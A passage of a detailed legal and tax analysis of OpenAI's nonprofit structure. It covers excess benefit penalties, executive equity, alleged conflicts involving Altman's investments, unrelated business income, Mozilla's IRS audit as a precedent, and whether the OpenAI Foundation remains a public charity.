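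When the IRS decides whether to revoke the charity's exemption as well, it compares the size of the excess with the charity's charitable work. It also considers whether the excess was repeated, whether the charity had safeguards, and whether anyone corrected the problem. Correction counts for much more if the charity found the problem before the IRS did.

The case of the Association for Honest Attorneys involved both penalties. Its chief executive, Ms. Farr, had used its bank account for cash withdrawals and personal purchases. She owed both the 25 percent and the 200 percent tax, and the association lost its exemption.

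### How a charity can protect high pay

Section 4958 doesn't apply to fixed payments under a person's first contract with a charity if the person was not already a disqualified person. This initial contract exception follows the reasoning in *United Cancer Council*, where the fundraising company had bargained as an outsider. If OpenAI hired a finance chief from another company and promised a huge fixed salary, the exception could cover it. But if the charity can end the contract without penalty, the exception lasts only until the earliest date it could do so, which means an executive employed at will would lose the protection quickly.

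The exception is unlikely to help OpenAI's founders. Altman was one of the charity's four founding directors, according to ABC News, and Brockman was also a founder. Both had been influential at the charity for years before there was any equity to give them.

Founders have to rely on the presumption of reasonableness instead. The IRS must presume that pay is reasonable, or that a property deal was at a fair price, if the charity meets three conditions:

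- A board or committee whose members have no conflict of interest approves the arrangement in advance.
- It first obtains and relies on suitable data about what comparable people earn or comparable property costs.
- It records its reasons by its next meeting or within 60 days, whichever is later.

A board member has a conflict if the insider supervises the member or approves the member's pay, or if the member has a material financial interest in the outcome. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumption that a transaction is not an excess benefit transaction* (2019) allows the approving board to belong to a company the charity controls.

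The IRS can overcome the presumption only with evidence that outweighs the charity's data. It won't tell a charity in advance whether the charity has met the conditions for the presumption. A 2017 Senate bill would in effect have abolished the presumption. It would also have taxed charities themselves on excess benefits unless they followed minimum standards of diligence. Neither provision became law.

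OpenAI's rule that only directors without a financial stake could vote on payouts would help it meet the first condition. OpenAI has not published the board's minutes or what salary or equity data the board used.

### Equity that comes from the company

OpenAI's executives received their equity from the for-profit company. Section 4958 still applies if the charity controls the company, because a benefit from a controlled company counts as a benefit from the charity.

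A charity controls a corporation if it owns more than half of the stock "by vote or value". The OpenAI Foundation owns only 26 percent of OpenAI Group by value, but its Class N stock lets it choose every director. Electing directors is the main thing shareholders vote on, so the IRS would have a good argument that the Foundation holds more than half of the vote. OpenAI has also told regulators and the public for two years that the nonprofit is in control, so it would be awkward for it to tell the IRS the opposite.

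The old capped-profit company was a partnership. For this tax, a charity controls a partnership if it owns more than half of the profits or capital, and the right to manage the partnership doesn't count. The nonprofit managed the company, but on the petitioners' figures it was due at most 2 percent of the profits until Microsoft reached its cap. It is unclear how the IRS would measure a share that changes so much. The nonprofit could therefore have controlled the company under the test for keeping its exemption but not under the test for this tax.

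The founders might still owe the tax, because it also covers what a charity gives an insider directly. In 2019 the research, the staff and the name had all belonged to the nonprofit. If the nonprofit let founders take too large a share of a venture built from those assets, the IRS could say the excess came from the nonprofit itself. Another rule covers benefits a charity passes through an intermediary on the understanding that they will reach an insider.

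### How the IRS lost *Caracci*

To prove an excess benefit, the IRS must show what something was worth, and its best-known attempt failed. The Fifth Circuit's *Caracci v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2006) concerns a Mississippi family that ran three tax-exempt home health care agencies called Sta-Home. At least 95 percent of Sta-Home's income came from Medicare and Medicaid. Medicare reimbursed only costs, and it refused an average of 0.7 percent of those, so Sta-Home lost more money as it treated more patients.

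In 1995 the agencies transferred all their assets to new companies that the family owned, and the new companies took on the agencies' debts in exchange. The family had obtained two appraisals, and both valued the assets at less than the debts.

Four years later the IRS decided that the family had received $18.5 million too much and demanded $256 million. The two taxes together equal 225 percent of the excess, or about $42 million here. The IRS demanded about six times that, apparently because it billed each company and five family members for the same tax, even though it could have collected that tax only once.

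The IRS had taken the $18.5 million from a short, explicitly provisional internal memo and had made no allowance for the debts. It defended the figure until the trial, where its own expert witness admitted that the tax notices were "excessive", "incorrect" and "erroneous". That expert had no experience with home health care and had spent two days in Mississippi, one of them in a hotel room trying to track down his lost luggage. The family's expert, whom the IRS had tried to hire, had spent eight weeks there.

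The Tax Court rejected both experts' valuations and made its own. It found an excess of a little over $5 million and upheld $69.7 million in taxes. Caplin & Drysdale's *The Tax Court Decides the Opening Skirmish*, a law firm's commentary, called the case compelling evidence of how important the new penalties were. In 2006 the Fifth Circuit reversed the decision and held that the family had received no excess and owed nothing. It didn't send the case back to the Tax Court, because it found "so many legal and factual errors", as quoted in Miller & Chevalier's *Fifth Circuit Reverses Tax Court’s Valuation in Conversion of Exempt Organization*.

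Some of this was carelessness that the IRS could avoid next time. But the experts disagreed by millions of dollars even about the value of Sta-Home, a fairly simple business with five years of accounts and 13 sales of other home health agencies to compare it with. In 2019, OpenAI had almost no revenue and no close equivalent. The Sta-Home family also benefited from getting its appraisals at the time of the deal. OpenAI describes its 2019 valuation as covering what the nonprofit transferred to the company, not what each executive received.

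### Whether Brockman's stake is reasonable pay

A stake of nearly $30 billion is about 3.5 percent of the company at its 2026 valuation of $852 billion. Whether that is too much depends partly on the date the law sets for valuing the stake.

For a fixed payment, the IRS looks at the facts on the day the parties signed the contract. Stock that an employee forfeits by leaving early can count as fixed if the contract specifies the amount. If someone at the charity or the company had discretion over the amount, the IRS considers the facts up to the date of payment, but not later ones.

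If OpenAI promised Brockman a definite stake in 2019, the $30 billion figure is nearly irrelevant. Suppose he got 5 percent of a business then worth $1 billion, in return for four years of work. That would be $12.5 million a year, which is a lot for a charity but not obviously too much for a leader of a top AI lab. But if the board made later grants at its discretion, the IRS could value those at the much higher prices of the years in which he received them.

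The definition of reasonable pay also helps him. Pay is reasonable if it is what similar organizations, "whether taxable or tax-exempt", would ordinarily pay for similar work. OpenAI can therefore compare itself with AI start-ups rather than with charities such as museums, and founders of successful start-ups often own more than 3.5 percent. This fits OpenAI's argument that it had to offer equity to compete for employees.

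A critic could object to comparing OpenAI's founders with the founders of an ordinary start-up, who own large stakes because they owned the whole company at the beginning. Nobody owned OpenAI, because its founders had set up a charity. Anything they received later had to be pay for their work, so the right comparison may be with senior executives hired by a start-up, who usually get smaller stakes. This objection is fairly strong, but it would only reduce the amount that counts as reasonable.

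OpenAI also needs to document pay when it provides it. A benefit counts as pay only if the organization clearly indicated that intent in writing at the time. A signed employment contract or a tax form reporting the stock would meet this requirement. Without such a record, the IRS can treat the benefit's entire value as excess, regardless of how much work the person did.

The recapitalization is probably a bigger risk than the original grant. A contract counts as new if the amount payable changes more than incidentally, and replacing a capped interest with an uncapped one could be such a change. If so, the IRS would compare what Brockman received in October 2025 with what he gave up, using 2025 prices. What he gave up may have been worth as much as what he received, and the IRS may also take his past work into account. OpenAI hasn't published the terms on which individual executives converted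 their interests.

The time limit for assessing the tax helps the founders on the older grants. The IRS has three years from the charity's return if the return disclosed the transaction, and six years if it didn't. For stock that vested in 2019, the six-year period would end around the end of 2026. For the 2025 exchange, the IRS has until at least about 2029.

### Altman's outside companies

Altman reportedly holds no direct equity in OpenAI, and Fortune (2024) gave his salary as $76,001, which is not excessive. The accusations against him concern companies he has invested in that do business with OpenAI.

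In a July 2025 complaint to the IRS, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had abandoned important nonprofit safeguards and allowed conflicts of interest involving Altman and the board. According to Coinlive (2025), the group said that Altman could profit personally from OpenAI's dealings with the nuclear fusion company Helion, the aging research company Retro Bio, and the payments company Stripe. The IRS has announced no findings.

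OpenAI had responded to similar accusations two months earlier in its letter to California's attorney general. It said that the nonprofit had always operated exclusively for its charitable purpose and pointed to its tightened conflict-of-interest policy. This response reasonably answers the claim that safeguards were missing, but it doesn't address any particular deal.

The House Oversight Committee took up the same subject on May 8, 2026, when its chairman, James Comer, wrote to Altman. He said the committee was investigating whether company executives use charitable money to inflate the value of other companies they own. He asked for a briefing and all of OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015, with a deadline of May 22.

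The most specific accusation in Comer's letter is about Helion and comes from the Wall Street Journal. Altman had invested $375 million in Helion in 2021. The newspaper reported that he later proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in the company at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. Some employees reportedly stayed out of a Slack channel about the investment because they feared their messages might end up in court.

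At that price, $500 million would buy about 1.4 percent of Helion, a stake worth less than $85 million at the old valuation. If the old valuation was right, OpenAI would have overpaid by more than $400 million, and Altman would have gained along with Helion's other shareholders. But start-ups' valuations sometimes multiply that quickly, and an investment at a fair price gives nobody an excess benefit.

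The tax also depends on Altman's share of Helion. If he and other disqualified persons held more than 35 percent of the votes, Helion would be a disqualified person itself, and the tax would apply to the whole overpayment. Otherwise the IRS would have to show that the money reached Altman indirectly. Comer did not give Altman's percentage or say that OpenAI had gone ahead with the investment. He made no findings and did not accuse anyone of breaking tax law.

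Altman's low salary would not be much of a defense if OpenAI did overpay one of his companies. Because of the rule on written intent, OpenAI could not later relabel the overpayment as salary to make up for his low pay.

Comer also noted that Brockman owned stakes in two start-ups backed by Altman and in Altman's family fund. Owning these stakes breaks no tax rule, but if Brockman had helped approve a deal that benefited one of the start-ups or the fund, the approval would not count toward the presumption of reasonableness.

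Several of OpenAI's directors have other interests in the industry, as directors with industry experience usually do. OpenAI's letter identifies Adam D'Angelo as chief executive of Quora, whose Poe app sells access to chatbots, including OpenAI's. Adebayo Ogunlesi runs Global Infrastructure Partners, which invests in data centers. The letter lists former posts at Salesforce, Twitter and Facebook for Bret Taylor, the chair, but not Sierra, the AI company he co-founded. The tax would apply only if a director, or a company that counts as a disqualified person, received more from OpenAI than they gave in return.

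### The tax on pay above $1 million

Even if every insider's pay is reasonable, OpenAI may owe tax under section 4960, which Congress enacted in 2017. The employer pays 21 percent of whatever a covered employee earns above $1 million in a year, plus 21 percent of certain large severance payments. For a covered employee who earned $11 million, the employer would owe $2.1 million.

Pay from a related organization counts, so a charity can't avoid the tax by having its subsidiary pay the salaries. The Treasury again treats a corporation as related if the charity owns more than half of its stock by vote or value. Whether OpenAI Group is related would again depend on the Foundation's Class N stock.

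The tax originally covered only a charity's five highest-paid employees each year, and anyone in that group stayed covered permanently. In 2025 Congress extended it to everyone the charity has employed in any tax year since 2016, including former employees. The change applies to tax years that begin after 2025.

This could affect OpenAI more than most charities because its researchers worked for the nonprofit until 2019. Anyone the nonprofit employed in 2017 or 2018 who now works for OpenAI Group is probably a covered employee, while someone who joined the company in 2023 and never worked for the nonprofit is not. If the nonprofit and OpenAI Group are related, the tax would apply to the early employee's pay above $1 million, including new stock as it vests. It probably wouldn't apply to most of Brockman's $30 billion, because growth in the value of stock that has already vested isn't pay.

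## When a charity's business income is taxed

A charity can keep its exemption and still owe corporate tax on some of its income. The tax on unrelated business income dates from 1950, a few years after supporters of New York University's law school bought the Mueller macaroni company for the school's benefit and claimed that its profits were exempt. The tax's main aim, according to a Treasury regulation reproduced by the Bradford Tax Institute, was to stop charities' side businesses from competing unfairly with companies that pay tax.

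### What counts as unrelated

A charity owes the tax on income that meets all three parts of a test:

- The income comes from a trade or business, which generally means selling goods or services to make money.
- The charity carries on the business regularly. A hospital auxiliary that runs a sandwich stand for two weeks at a state fair does not.
- The business is not substantially related to the charity's exempt purpose. Spending the profits on that purpose doesn't make the business related.

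A charity pays the ordinary corporate tax rate, now 21 percent, on income from a business unrelated to its charitable purpose. The IRS doesn't tax income from a related activity, even if the activity is a business.

Whether an AI lab owes tax on its business income depends mostly on whether the business is related to its charitable purpose. A charity that made a $10 billion profit by selling a chatbot directly would owe $2.1 billion if the business was unrelated to that purpose and nothing if the business furthered it. A charity with that much unrelated business would probably also fail the operational test, which is a more serious problem than the tax.

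### Income that escapes the tax

Some income is free of the tax even if it has nothing to do with the charity's purpose. The exclusions in the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 512* that matter most to a technology charity are:

- dividends and interest
- royalties, meaning payments for the use of a patent, copyright, trademark or similar right
- gains from selling property, such as shares, that is not the charity's stock in trade
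- fees for research done for a government, and for any research by a university or hospital
- fees for research by an organization that mainly does fundamental research and makes the results freely available to the public.

The last exclusion would have suited the lab that OpenAI described to the IRS in 2016, but it would not cover a lab that keeps its results secret. It also covers only payment for doing research, not revenue from a product based on that research.

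Borrowing can make a charity's otherwise excluded investment income taxable. If a charity borrows half the price of a block of shares, about half of the dividends become taxable under section 514 of the Internal Revenue Code. The section makes an exception for property that the charity uses for its exempt purpose.

These rules are generous to the OpenAI Foundation now that it holds shares in a corporation. Dividends from OpenAI Group would be free of this tax. If the Foundation sold shares at a gain of $10 billion to fund grants, it would not owe the $2.1 billion in tax that an ordinary corporation would owe.

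OpenAI's nonprofit was more exposed to tax on business income before October 2025, assuming the operating company was a partnership for tax purposes. A charity that is a partner owes tax on its share of the partnership's unrelated profit in the year the partnership earns it, even if the charity receives no cash. The nonprofit probably owed little or nothing, because the company was spending more than it earned.

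### Why charities use taxable subsidiaries

Mooney, in *OpenAI and the Pairing of Charities with For-profit LLCs*, says that running a very profitable business inside a charity is inefficient under tax law, because income that isn't sufficiently related to its charitable purpose is taxable. He lists Burning Man, the TED conferences and the Nature Conservancy among the charities paired with for-profit companies.

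That can't be the whole explanation, because a subsidiary doesn't avoid the tax. A charity that runs an unrelated business pays 21 percent of the profit in tax. If it moves the business into a corporation, the corporation pays 21 percent and the charity receives the rest as an untaxed dividend, so the charity ends up with the same amount.

A subsidiary corporation protects a charity's tax exemption because the subsidiary's business normally doesn't count as the charity's. The Nonprofit Law Blog's *Unrelated Business Income Tax Explained* recommends considering one when a charity's non-exempt business might be more than insubstantial. The corporation also limits the charity's liability and can offer employees stock.

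This protection is expensive for a charity whose business furthers its purpose, because the corporation owes tax on profits the charity could have earned tax-free. If OpenAI Group made a taxable profit of $10 billion, the tax on the Foundation's 26 percent share would be about $546 million. If selling ChatGPT is charitable, as OpenAI's defense requires, the Foundation would not have owed that tax had it held its share as a partner.

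### A dividend and a royalty compared

A subsidiary can deduct royalties, but not dividends, from its taxable profit. Without a special rule, a charity could license its name to a subsidiary and set the royalty equal to the subsidiary's whole profit, which would then go untaxed. Section 512(b)(13) prevents this by taxing the charity on interest, rent, royalties and annuities from a company it controls.

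Suppose a charity wholly owns a company that makes $100 million from an unrelated business and pays all of it to the charity. The table excludes state taxes and assumes the royalty is a fair price for whatever the charity licenses.

| | Dividend | Royalty without the special rule | Royalty under section 512(b)(13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's tax | $21 million | $0 | $0 |
| Payment to the charity | $79 million | $100 million | $100 million |
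| Charity's tax | $0 | $0 | $21 million |
| Charity keeps | $79 million | $100 million | $79 million |

The Tax Adviser's *Tax Clinic* points out that the rule treats a charity more harshly when it deals with its own group than with unrelated companies. A charity that licensed the same name to an unrelated company would keep the full $100 million.

According to the IRS's *Publication 598*, the charity owes tax on the payment only to the extent that it reduces the company's "net unrelated income" or increases its net unrelated loss. For an ordinary taxable company, net unrelated income is income that would be unrelated if the company were a charity with the same purposes as its parent. If the company's business furthers the parent's mission, the company can deduct the royalty and the parent owes nothing on it. A charity therefore has a financial reason to describe its subsidiary's products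 as part of its mission.

Outside shareholders also change the comparison. If OpenAI Group made $100 million and paid out all its after-tax profit as dividends, the Foundation would receive $20.5 million. If it paid the Foundation a $100 million royalty instead, the Foundation would keep at least $79 million and the other shareholders would get nothing. They would have good reason to object unless the license was worth that much.

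The Foundation may not have much to license. OpenAI told California's attorney general in 2025 that the nonprofit would have access to the new company's intellectual property, which suggests that the company owns most of it. Dividends and share sales are likely to matter far more to the Foundation than royalties.

### Whether OpenAI Group is a controlled company

Under section 512(b)(13), as under the penalty tax on insiders, control of a corporation means owning more than half of its stock by vote or value. In 1997, Congress lowered the threshold for section 512(b)(13) from 80 percent, partly because charities had found it easy to stay below that level.

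The Foundation's 26 percent of the equity is well under half by value. Its warrant might count as stock, because the tax code's ownership rules can treat someone who holds an option to buy shares as already owning them. Assuming all shares are worth the same, the warrant would still have to cover new shares equal to about 48 percent of the existing ones to push the Foundation's stake past half, which seems unlikely.

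Voting power is a different matter because of the Foundation's Class N shares. On three assumptions, OpenAI Group is probably a controlled company:

- Class N shares are stock for tax purposes, although they carry little or no right to profits.
- The law measures votes mainly by the power to elect directors.
- The other shareholders can't veto so many decisions that electing the board means little.

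*Alumax v. Commissioner* (1997) provides some authority on the last two. The case was about whether companies could file a consolidated tax return, and the Tax Court considered both the power to elect directors and the limits on what those directors could decide. The threshold in that case was 80 percent of the vote, so a court might need much stronger limits to find that the Foundation has less than half.

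The answer would matter if, for example, the Foundation sold shares and lent OpenAI Group $10 billion at 5 percent, earning $500 million a year in interest. If OpenAI Group is controlled and its business is unrelated to the Foundation's purpose, the Foundation would owe $105 million of that in tax, even in years when the company lost money. If either condition is false, it would owe nothing.

### Charities that look like businesses

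Paying the tax on unrelated income doesn't protect a charity's exemption from the commerciality doctrine.

The doctrine's usual starting point is *Better Business Bureau v. United States* (1945), a case about social security taxes under a law with nearly the same wording as the charitable exemption. The bureau warned the public about fraud and claimed to be educational. The Supreme Court found a "commercial hue" in its work because it also aimed to make business more profitable. The Court objected to that purpose. It did not hold that a charity with a good purpose could fail to qualify for exemption because it advertised or set its prices the way merchants do.

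In *Living Faith v. Commissioner* (1991), the Seventh Circuit refused exemption to a nonprofit that ran vegetarian restaurants and health food stores in keeping with Seventh-day Adventist teaching on diet. The court accepted that the group's beliefs were sincere. But the restaurants competed with commercial ones, kept similar hours, advertised, and set prices with formulas common in the food trade, and the organization did not rely on donations.

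In *Airlie Foundation v. IRS* (2003), a federal district court upheld the loss of a Virginia conference center's tax exemption. The main factors it listed were competition with commercial firms, pricing, the extent of below-cost services, and whether the organization's reserves are reasonable. It also considered advertising and donations. Airlie's prices and its subsidies for some customers counted in its favor, but the court ruled against it because it competed with commercial venues, spent heavily on advertising, and earned a lot from weddings and other special events.

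The doctrine has a weak basis in the statute. Section 501(c)(3) requires an exempt purpose and forbids inurement, but it does not forbid a charity from resembling a business. When Congress wanted to deny exemption for a particular kind of commerce, it did so explicitly, as in 1986 for organizations that mainly sell ordinary insurance. The doctrine also conflicts with the Treasury's rule that a charity may run a substantial business that furthers its purpose. And a tax on unrelated business income would be pointless if any commercial income ended the exemption.

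Courts usually reconcile these rules by treating commercial behavior as evidence of an organization's real purpose. This is reasonable in principle, but the evidence is often poor. Most nonprofit hospitals advertise, compete with for-profit ones and get very little of their money from donations, yet they keep their exemptions. In *Presbyterian and Reformed Publishing Co. v. Commissioner* (1984), the Third Circuit restored the exemption of a religious publisher whose books had begun to sell well. It refused to treat success as proof that the publisher's purpose had changed.

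The *Airlie* factors give a mixed result for OpenAI's business. OpenAI competes directly with Google and Anthropic, advertises, and has relied on investors rather than donors since 2019. In its favor, it offers free access to ChatGPT, which it counted more than 500 million people as using in May 2025. A court might treat the free access as a service provided below cost. But start-ups often give products away to win customers, so it is only modest evidence of charity.

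OpenAI was most at risk from the doctrine before the recapitalization, when the company's sales probably counted as the charity's own. A new lab that sold its models directly from a charity would face the full risk.

### Mozilla's search money

The Mozilla Foundation, founded in 2003, tested several of these rules at once. Search companies paid it to include their search engines in the Firefox browser, and The Register (2008) reported that Google provided a large share of its revenue.

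In August 2005 the foundation created the Mozilla Corporation, a taxable subsidiary, and moved the search contracts and most of its staff there. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the corporation had about 36 people and the foundation had three. The FAQ explained that having the corporation earn the money would let the foundation achieve its goals while remaining tax-exempt. Hecker (2005), who ran the foundation's activities after the split, wrote in *The Mozilla Foundation Reorganization* that a taxable company also had more leeway to make business deals.

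Mozilla's revenue was growing fast. Search companies paid the foundation and the corporation $50.5 million in 2005, and about 95 percent of Mozilla's revenue that year came from a single contract, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Independent Auditors' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2006). The foundation's return for the year reported $28.8 million in program revenue but only $493,867 in direct public support, according to InternetNews' *Mozilla’s Millions by The Numbers*.

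The foundation treated the search payments it had received before the move as royalties, which are tax-free. It had a legal opinion supporting this for its main contract, but it admitted in the same statements that there was "no direct authority" on similar payments to nonprofits, so it set aside money in case the IRS disagreed. By contrast, it treated its income from Amazon's affiliate program as unrelated business income, and set aside $147,000 for the tax on it in 2005.

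The IRS began auditing the Mozilla Foundation's 2004 and 2005 tax years in November 2007. In September 2008 it told the foundation it intended to ask its National Office how to classify the search revenue, according to the foundation's statements for 2008. The foundation replied in December and had received no substantive answer ten months later. Meanwhile, the IRS extended the audit to 2006 and 2007.

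The IRS's detailed reasoning is not public, but its obvious argument was that Google was buying advertising or a service, not the use of Mozilla's name or software. In *Sierra Club v. Commissioner* (1996), the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind courts in California, held that a royalty is payment for the right to use intangible property and can't include payment for services. Mozilla could reply that Google was paying for a place in software that Mozilla would have written anyway. Neither argument is clearly better, since Google got both a position in the browser and the resulting traffic.

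In May 2011, the IRS accepted the Mozilla Foundation's Forms 990 for all four audited years without changes, including its classification as a public charity. Only the tax on the 2004 and 2005 search revenue remained in dispute, and that issue went to the IRS's appeals office, according to the foundation's statements for 2010. The foundation settled in 2012 for $1.5 million.

| End of year | Foundation's reserve | Related event |
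|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $13.3 million | Search contracts moved to the corporation in August |
| 2007 | $14.8 million | Audit began in November |
| 2009 | $16.1 million | Audit extended to 2006 and 2007 early in the year |
| 2010 | $12.0 million | IRS accepted the Forms 990 the following May |
| 2011 | $2.0 million | Settlement the following April |
| 2012 | $0 | Foundation paid $1.5 million in June |

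Baker (2012), in *Mozilla Foundation IRS Audit Now Closed*, called this a very positive result that freed $15 million for Mozilla's mission. According to the Mozilla Foundation's statements for 2011, the payment was less than 10 percent of the original $16 million liability. That comparison slightly overstates Mozilla's success, because the $16 million was Mozilla's own estimate and included state tax and interest. Still, the IRS accepted a small fraction of what it could have claimed, which suggests that it doubted its case.

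Mozilla had already paid far more to avoid having the same dispute every year. Once the corporation held the contracts, the search revenue was clearly subject to corporate tax, whether or not the payments were royalties. According to the Mozilla Foundation's statements for 2007, the corporation's income taxes for 2006 and 2007 came to about $36 million, more than twice the reserve for the whole dispute.

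The corporation later paid its parent both a dividend and a royalty. It paid a $2.5 million dividend in 2012. In December of that year, it agreed to replace its $10,000 annual fee for the Mozilla name with a royalty of 2 percent of its net revenue related to the trademarks, less certain expenses. The Mozilla Foundation estimated in its statements for 2012 that the next payment would be about $6 million. At the 35 percent federal rate then in effect, deducting $6 million would save the corporation $2.1 million in tax.

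The foundation would owe that tax instead only if the corporation's income was unrelated to the foundation's purpose and no exclusion applied. Cause IQ's *Program areas at Mozilla Foundation* reproduces a later description of a $19.3 million royalty as a return on investments that support public access to the internet. A charity would describe the royalty that way if it considered the business related to its purpose.

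### What Mozilla's case establishes for OpenAI

The Mozilla audit gives OpenAI's lawyers some support, though they don't mention it when they cite Mozilla. The IRS examined two full years in which a charity owned a large, profitable technology company, and it made no change to the charity's returns or its public charity status. The money in dispute came from contracts that the charity had held directly before it moved them to the subsidiary.

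But a settlement binds only the parties, and no court ruled on the search payments. OpenAI also couldn't use Mozilla's main argument, that the payments were royalties, for most of its income, because a ChatGPT subscription is payment for a service.

Mozilla's case doesn't show how the IRS would treat private investors, because Mozilla Corporation had none. The corporation also offered its employees no stock options. Baker (2005) described it in *Organizing the Mozilla Project Mozilla Corporation* as "not an investment vehicle or an IPO candidate". OpenAI Group is both, so an audit of OpenAI would raise questions about investors' and employees' returns that the IRS never had to ask about Mozilla.

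The two charities also told the IRS different things at the start. The Mozilla Foundation's list of its tax filings shows that its original application for exemption included an exhibit about a taxable subsidiary. Mozilla could therefore argue that the IRS knew about the subsidiary when it granted the exemption. OpenAI can't make the same argument because of what it told the IRS in 2016.

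## Whether the parent is a public charity or a private foundation

When the IRS audited the Mozilla Foundation, it accepted the foundation's classification as a public charity. The OpenAI Foundation also reports that it is a public charity, although it received only $4,433 in gifts in 2024 and now holds nearly all its wealth in one company. If it were classified as a private foundation, it would keep its tax exemption, but a limit on business ownership could end its control of OpenAI Group.

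### How the public support test works

A 501(c)(3) organization is a private foundation unless it fits one of several exceptions. Schools, hospitals and churches qualify for exceptions because of what they do, regardless of who funds them, which is probably why Hershey's school can rely on dividends from a chocolate company without being a private foundation. OpenAI's nonprofit depends on an exception for charities that get much of their money from the public.

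A charity passes the main test if at least one third of its support over five years is public support. Total support includes gifts, government grants, dividends, interest, rents and royalties. Public support includes only gifts and government grants, and one donor's gifts count only up to 2 percent of total support.

Suppose a charity receives $1 million over five years: $400,000 from one rich donor, $300,000 from hundreds of small donors, and $300,000 in dividends. Only $20,000 of the rich donor's gift counts as public support, because of the 2 percent limit. Together with the small donations, that makes $320,000, or 32 percent of the total, so the charity narrowly fails the one-third test. The 2 percent limit doesn't apply to money from governments or other publicly supported charities.

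A charity that gets less than one third of its support from the public or the government can still qualify as a public charity if it gets at least 10 percent and the facts and circumstances favor it. It has to keep seeking money from those sources, and the IRS also considers whether its board represents the community or just a few donors.

Both tests measure the support a charity receives, so a rise in the value of its shares has no effect. The tests also exclude gains from selling capital assets. Dividends count as support but not as public support, so they lower the percentage of support that is public. The distinction between gains and dividends is rather artificial for a charity that owns shares, because it can raise $1 billion by selling stock without changing its percentage, while a $1 billion dividend could turn it into a private foundation.

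### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI reported these amounts for the nonprofit on Schedule A of its 2024 return, the form on which charities calculate their public support:

| Year | Gifts | Investment income |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $2,661,461 | $96,633 |
| 2021 | $3,066 | $8,662 |
| 2022 | $1,611 | $42,874 |
| 2023 | $5,023,159 | $340,089 |
| 2024 | $4,433 | $686,838 |
| Total | $7,693,730 | $1,175,096 |

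Gifts made up 86.75 percent of the $8.9 million total, down from 98.78 percent in the previous year's calculation. OpenAI therefore easily passed the one-third test, with gifts worth less than 0.01 percent of what the charity owned a year later.

The public support percentage depends on who gave the money. With total support of $8.9 million, the 2 percent limit was about $177,000 per donor, and OpenAI reported that no donor subject to the limit had exceeded it. If one private donor had given all of the 2023 money, public support would have been 32.1 percent, just under a third. If another had also given all of the 2020 money, public support would have been about 4 percent.

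There is no sign that OpenAI misreported this. Dozens of people may have given moderate amounts, or the money may have come through other public charities. Rich people often give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity, and the IRS has treated such gifts as coming from the charity that holds the account. But a classification with such large consequences depends on a few gifts in two years.

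After the recapitalization, some commentators speculated that the OpenAI Foundation had become a private foundation. Ellen Aprill, who co-wrote *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, disagrees. In a paper summarized in UCLA Law's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, she explains why the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity and what would happen if it didn't.

The arithmetic supports her conclusion. In October 2025 the nonprofit exchanged one interest in the business for another, and neither the exchange nor the growth in value is a gift. If the new $130 billion stake had counted as a gift from one donor, public support would have dropped to about 2 percent.

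### What could change the result

The next table adds one item at a time to the 2020–2024 totals. The interest is what $1 billion in cash would earn in a year at 4 percent. The dividend is 1 percent of the Foundation's equity, which it valued at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, according to the New York Times report that Slashdot reproduced.

| Added item | Total support | Public support | Percentage |
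|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $8.9 million | $7.7 million | 86.8 |
| $10 billion gain from selling shares | $8.9 million | $7.7 million | 86.8 |
| $20 million gift from one donor | $28.9 million | $8.3 million | 28.7 |
| $40 million in interest | $48.9 million | $7.7 million | 15.7 |
| $1 billion gift from one donor | $1,009 million | $27.9 million | 2.8 |
| $1.4 billion dividend | $1,409 million | $7.7 million | 0.5 |

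The Foundation has so little public support that even the interest on money it had set aside for a year's grants would bring the public share of its total support below one third.

OpenAI wouldn't lose its public charity status by failing the test in a single year, because a charity that passes one year also qualifies the next. Its 2024 result therefore also covers 2025, and the earliest it could be a private foundation is 2026.

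The Foundation's public support may already have fallen below one third. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and awarded about $41 million in grants, so it needed another $27 million unless it planned to pay some of the grants later. If OpenAI Group gave it that money and nobody else gave anything in 2025, public support for 2021 to 2025 would be about 17 percent. The Foundation might then have to qualify under the 10 percent test in 2026. If it raised the money by selling shares instead, it would not have this problem. In 2028 the five-year period will no longer include the 2023 gifts, and the Foundation will need new gifts.

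A charity can exclude from the calculation an "unusual grant," meaning a large, unexpected gift that its public standing attracted. A gift from a founder or a director is less likely to qualify. According to UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire*, the founders of Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to give large portions of their stock to charity after the companies go public. If a founder gave $1 billion of that stock to the OpenAI Foundation, the gift could endanger the Foundation's status as a public charity.

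The Foundation could try to offset large dividends by raising more from the public. To pass the one-third test after a $1.4 billion dividend, it would need about $700 million in public support over the same five years, or about $156 million for the 10 percent test. Small donors may be reluctant to give to a charity that already has $167 billion.

The easiest way for the Foundation to remain a public charity is to take no dividends, sell shares when it needs cash, and spend the proceeds quickly. This would reduce its stake in OpenAI Group over time, but not its control.

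### The limit on owning a business

The 20 percent limit in section 4943 applies to the combined voting stock of the foundation and its disqualified persons, who include directors, large donors and their families. According to an IRS page archived on Longterm Wiki, the limit rises to 35 percent if an unrelated third party effectively controls the company, and a foundation may hold up to 2 percent in any case.

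On the simplest calculation, the OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent stake is six percentage points over the 20 percent limit. Each point is worth about $5.4 billion at the value in the foundation's 2025 return. A foundation over the limit owes 10 percent of the excess each year, and 200 percent if it still hasn't sold the excess by the end of the taxable period (KJK, *Private Foundation Excise Taxes and the Unique Problems Facing Entrepreneurs*, 2026).

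| Stock held by disqualified persons | Excess | Tax at 10 percent | Tax at 200 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 points, $32 billion | $3.2 billion a year | $65 billion |
| 4 percent | 10 points, $54 billion | $5.4 billion a year | $108 billion |

The Foundation would probably have time to avoid these taxes, because a private foundation that receives too much stock as a gift has five years to sell the excess. The IRS can allow another five years if the holding is unusually large or complex. CSUSB's *Foundation Granted Additional Time to Sell Excess Business Holdings* (2025) describes a foundation that got an extension after inheriting stock in a company with a large hotel business.

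It is less clear whether the Foundation would get the same five years, because it would exceed the limit through a change in its own status rather than a gift. With five years, it would have to sell about $6.5 billion of stock a year at 2025 prices, which should be manageable once the company is public.

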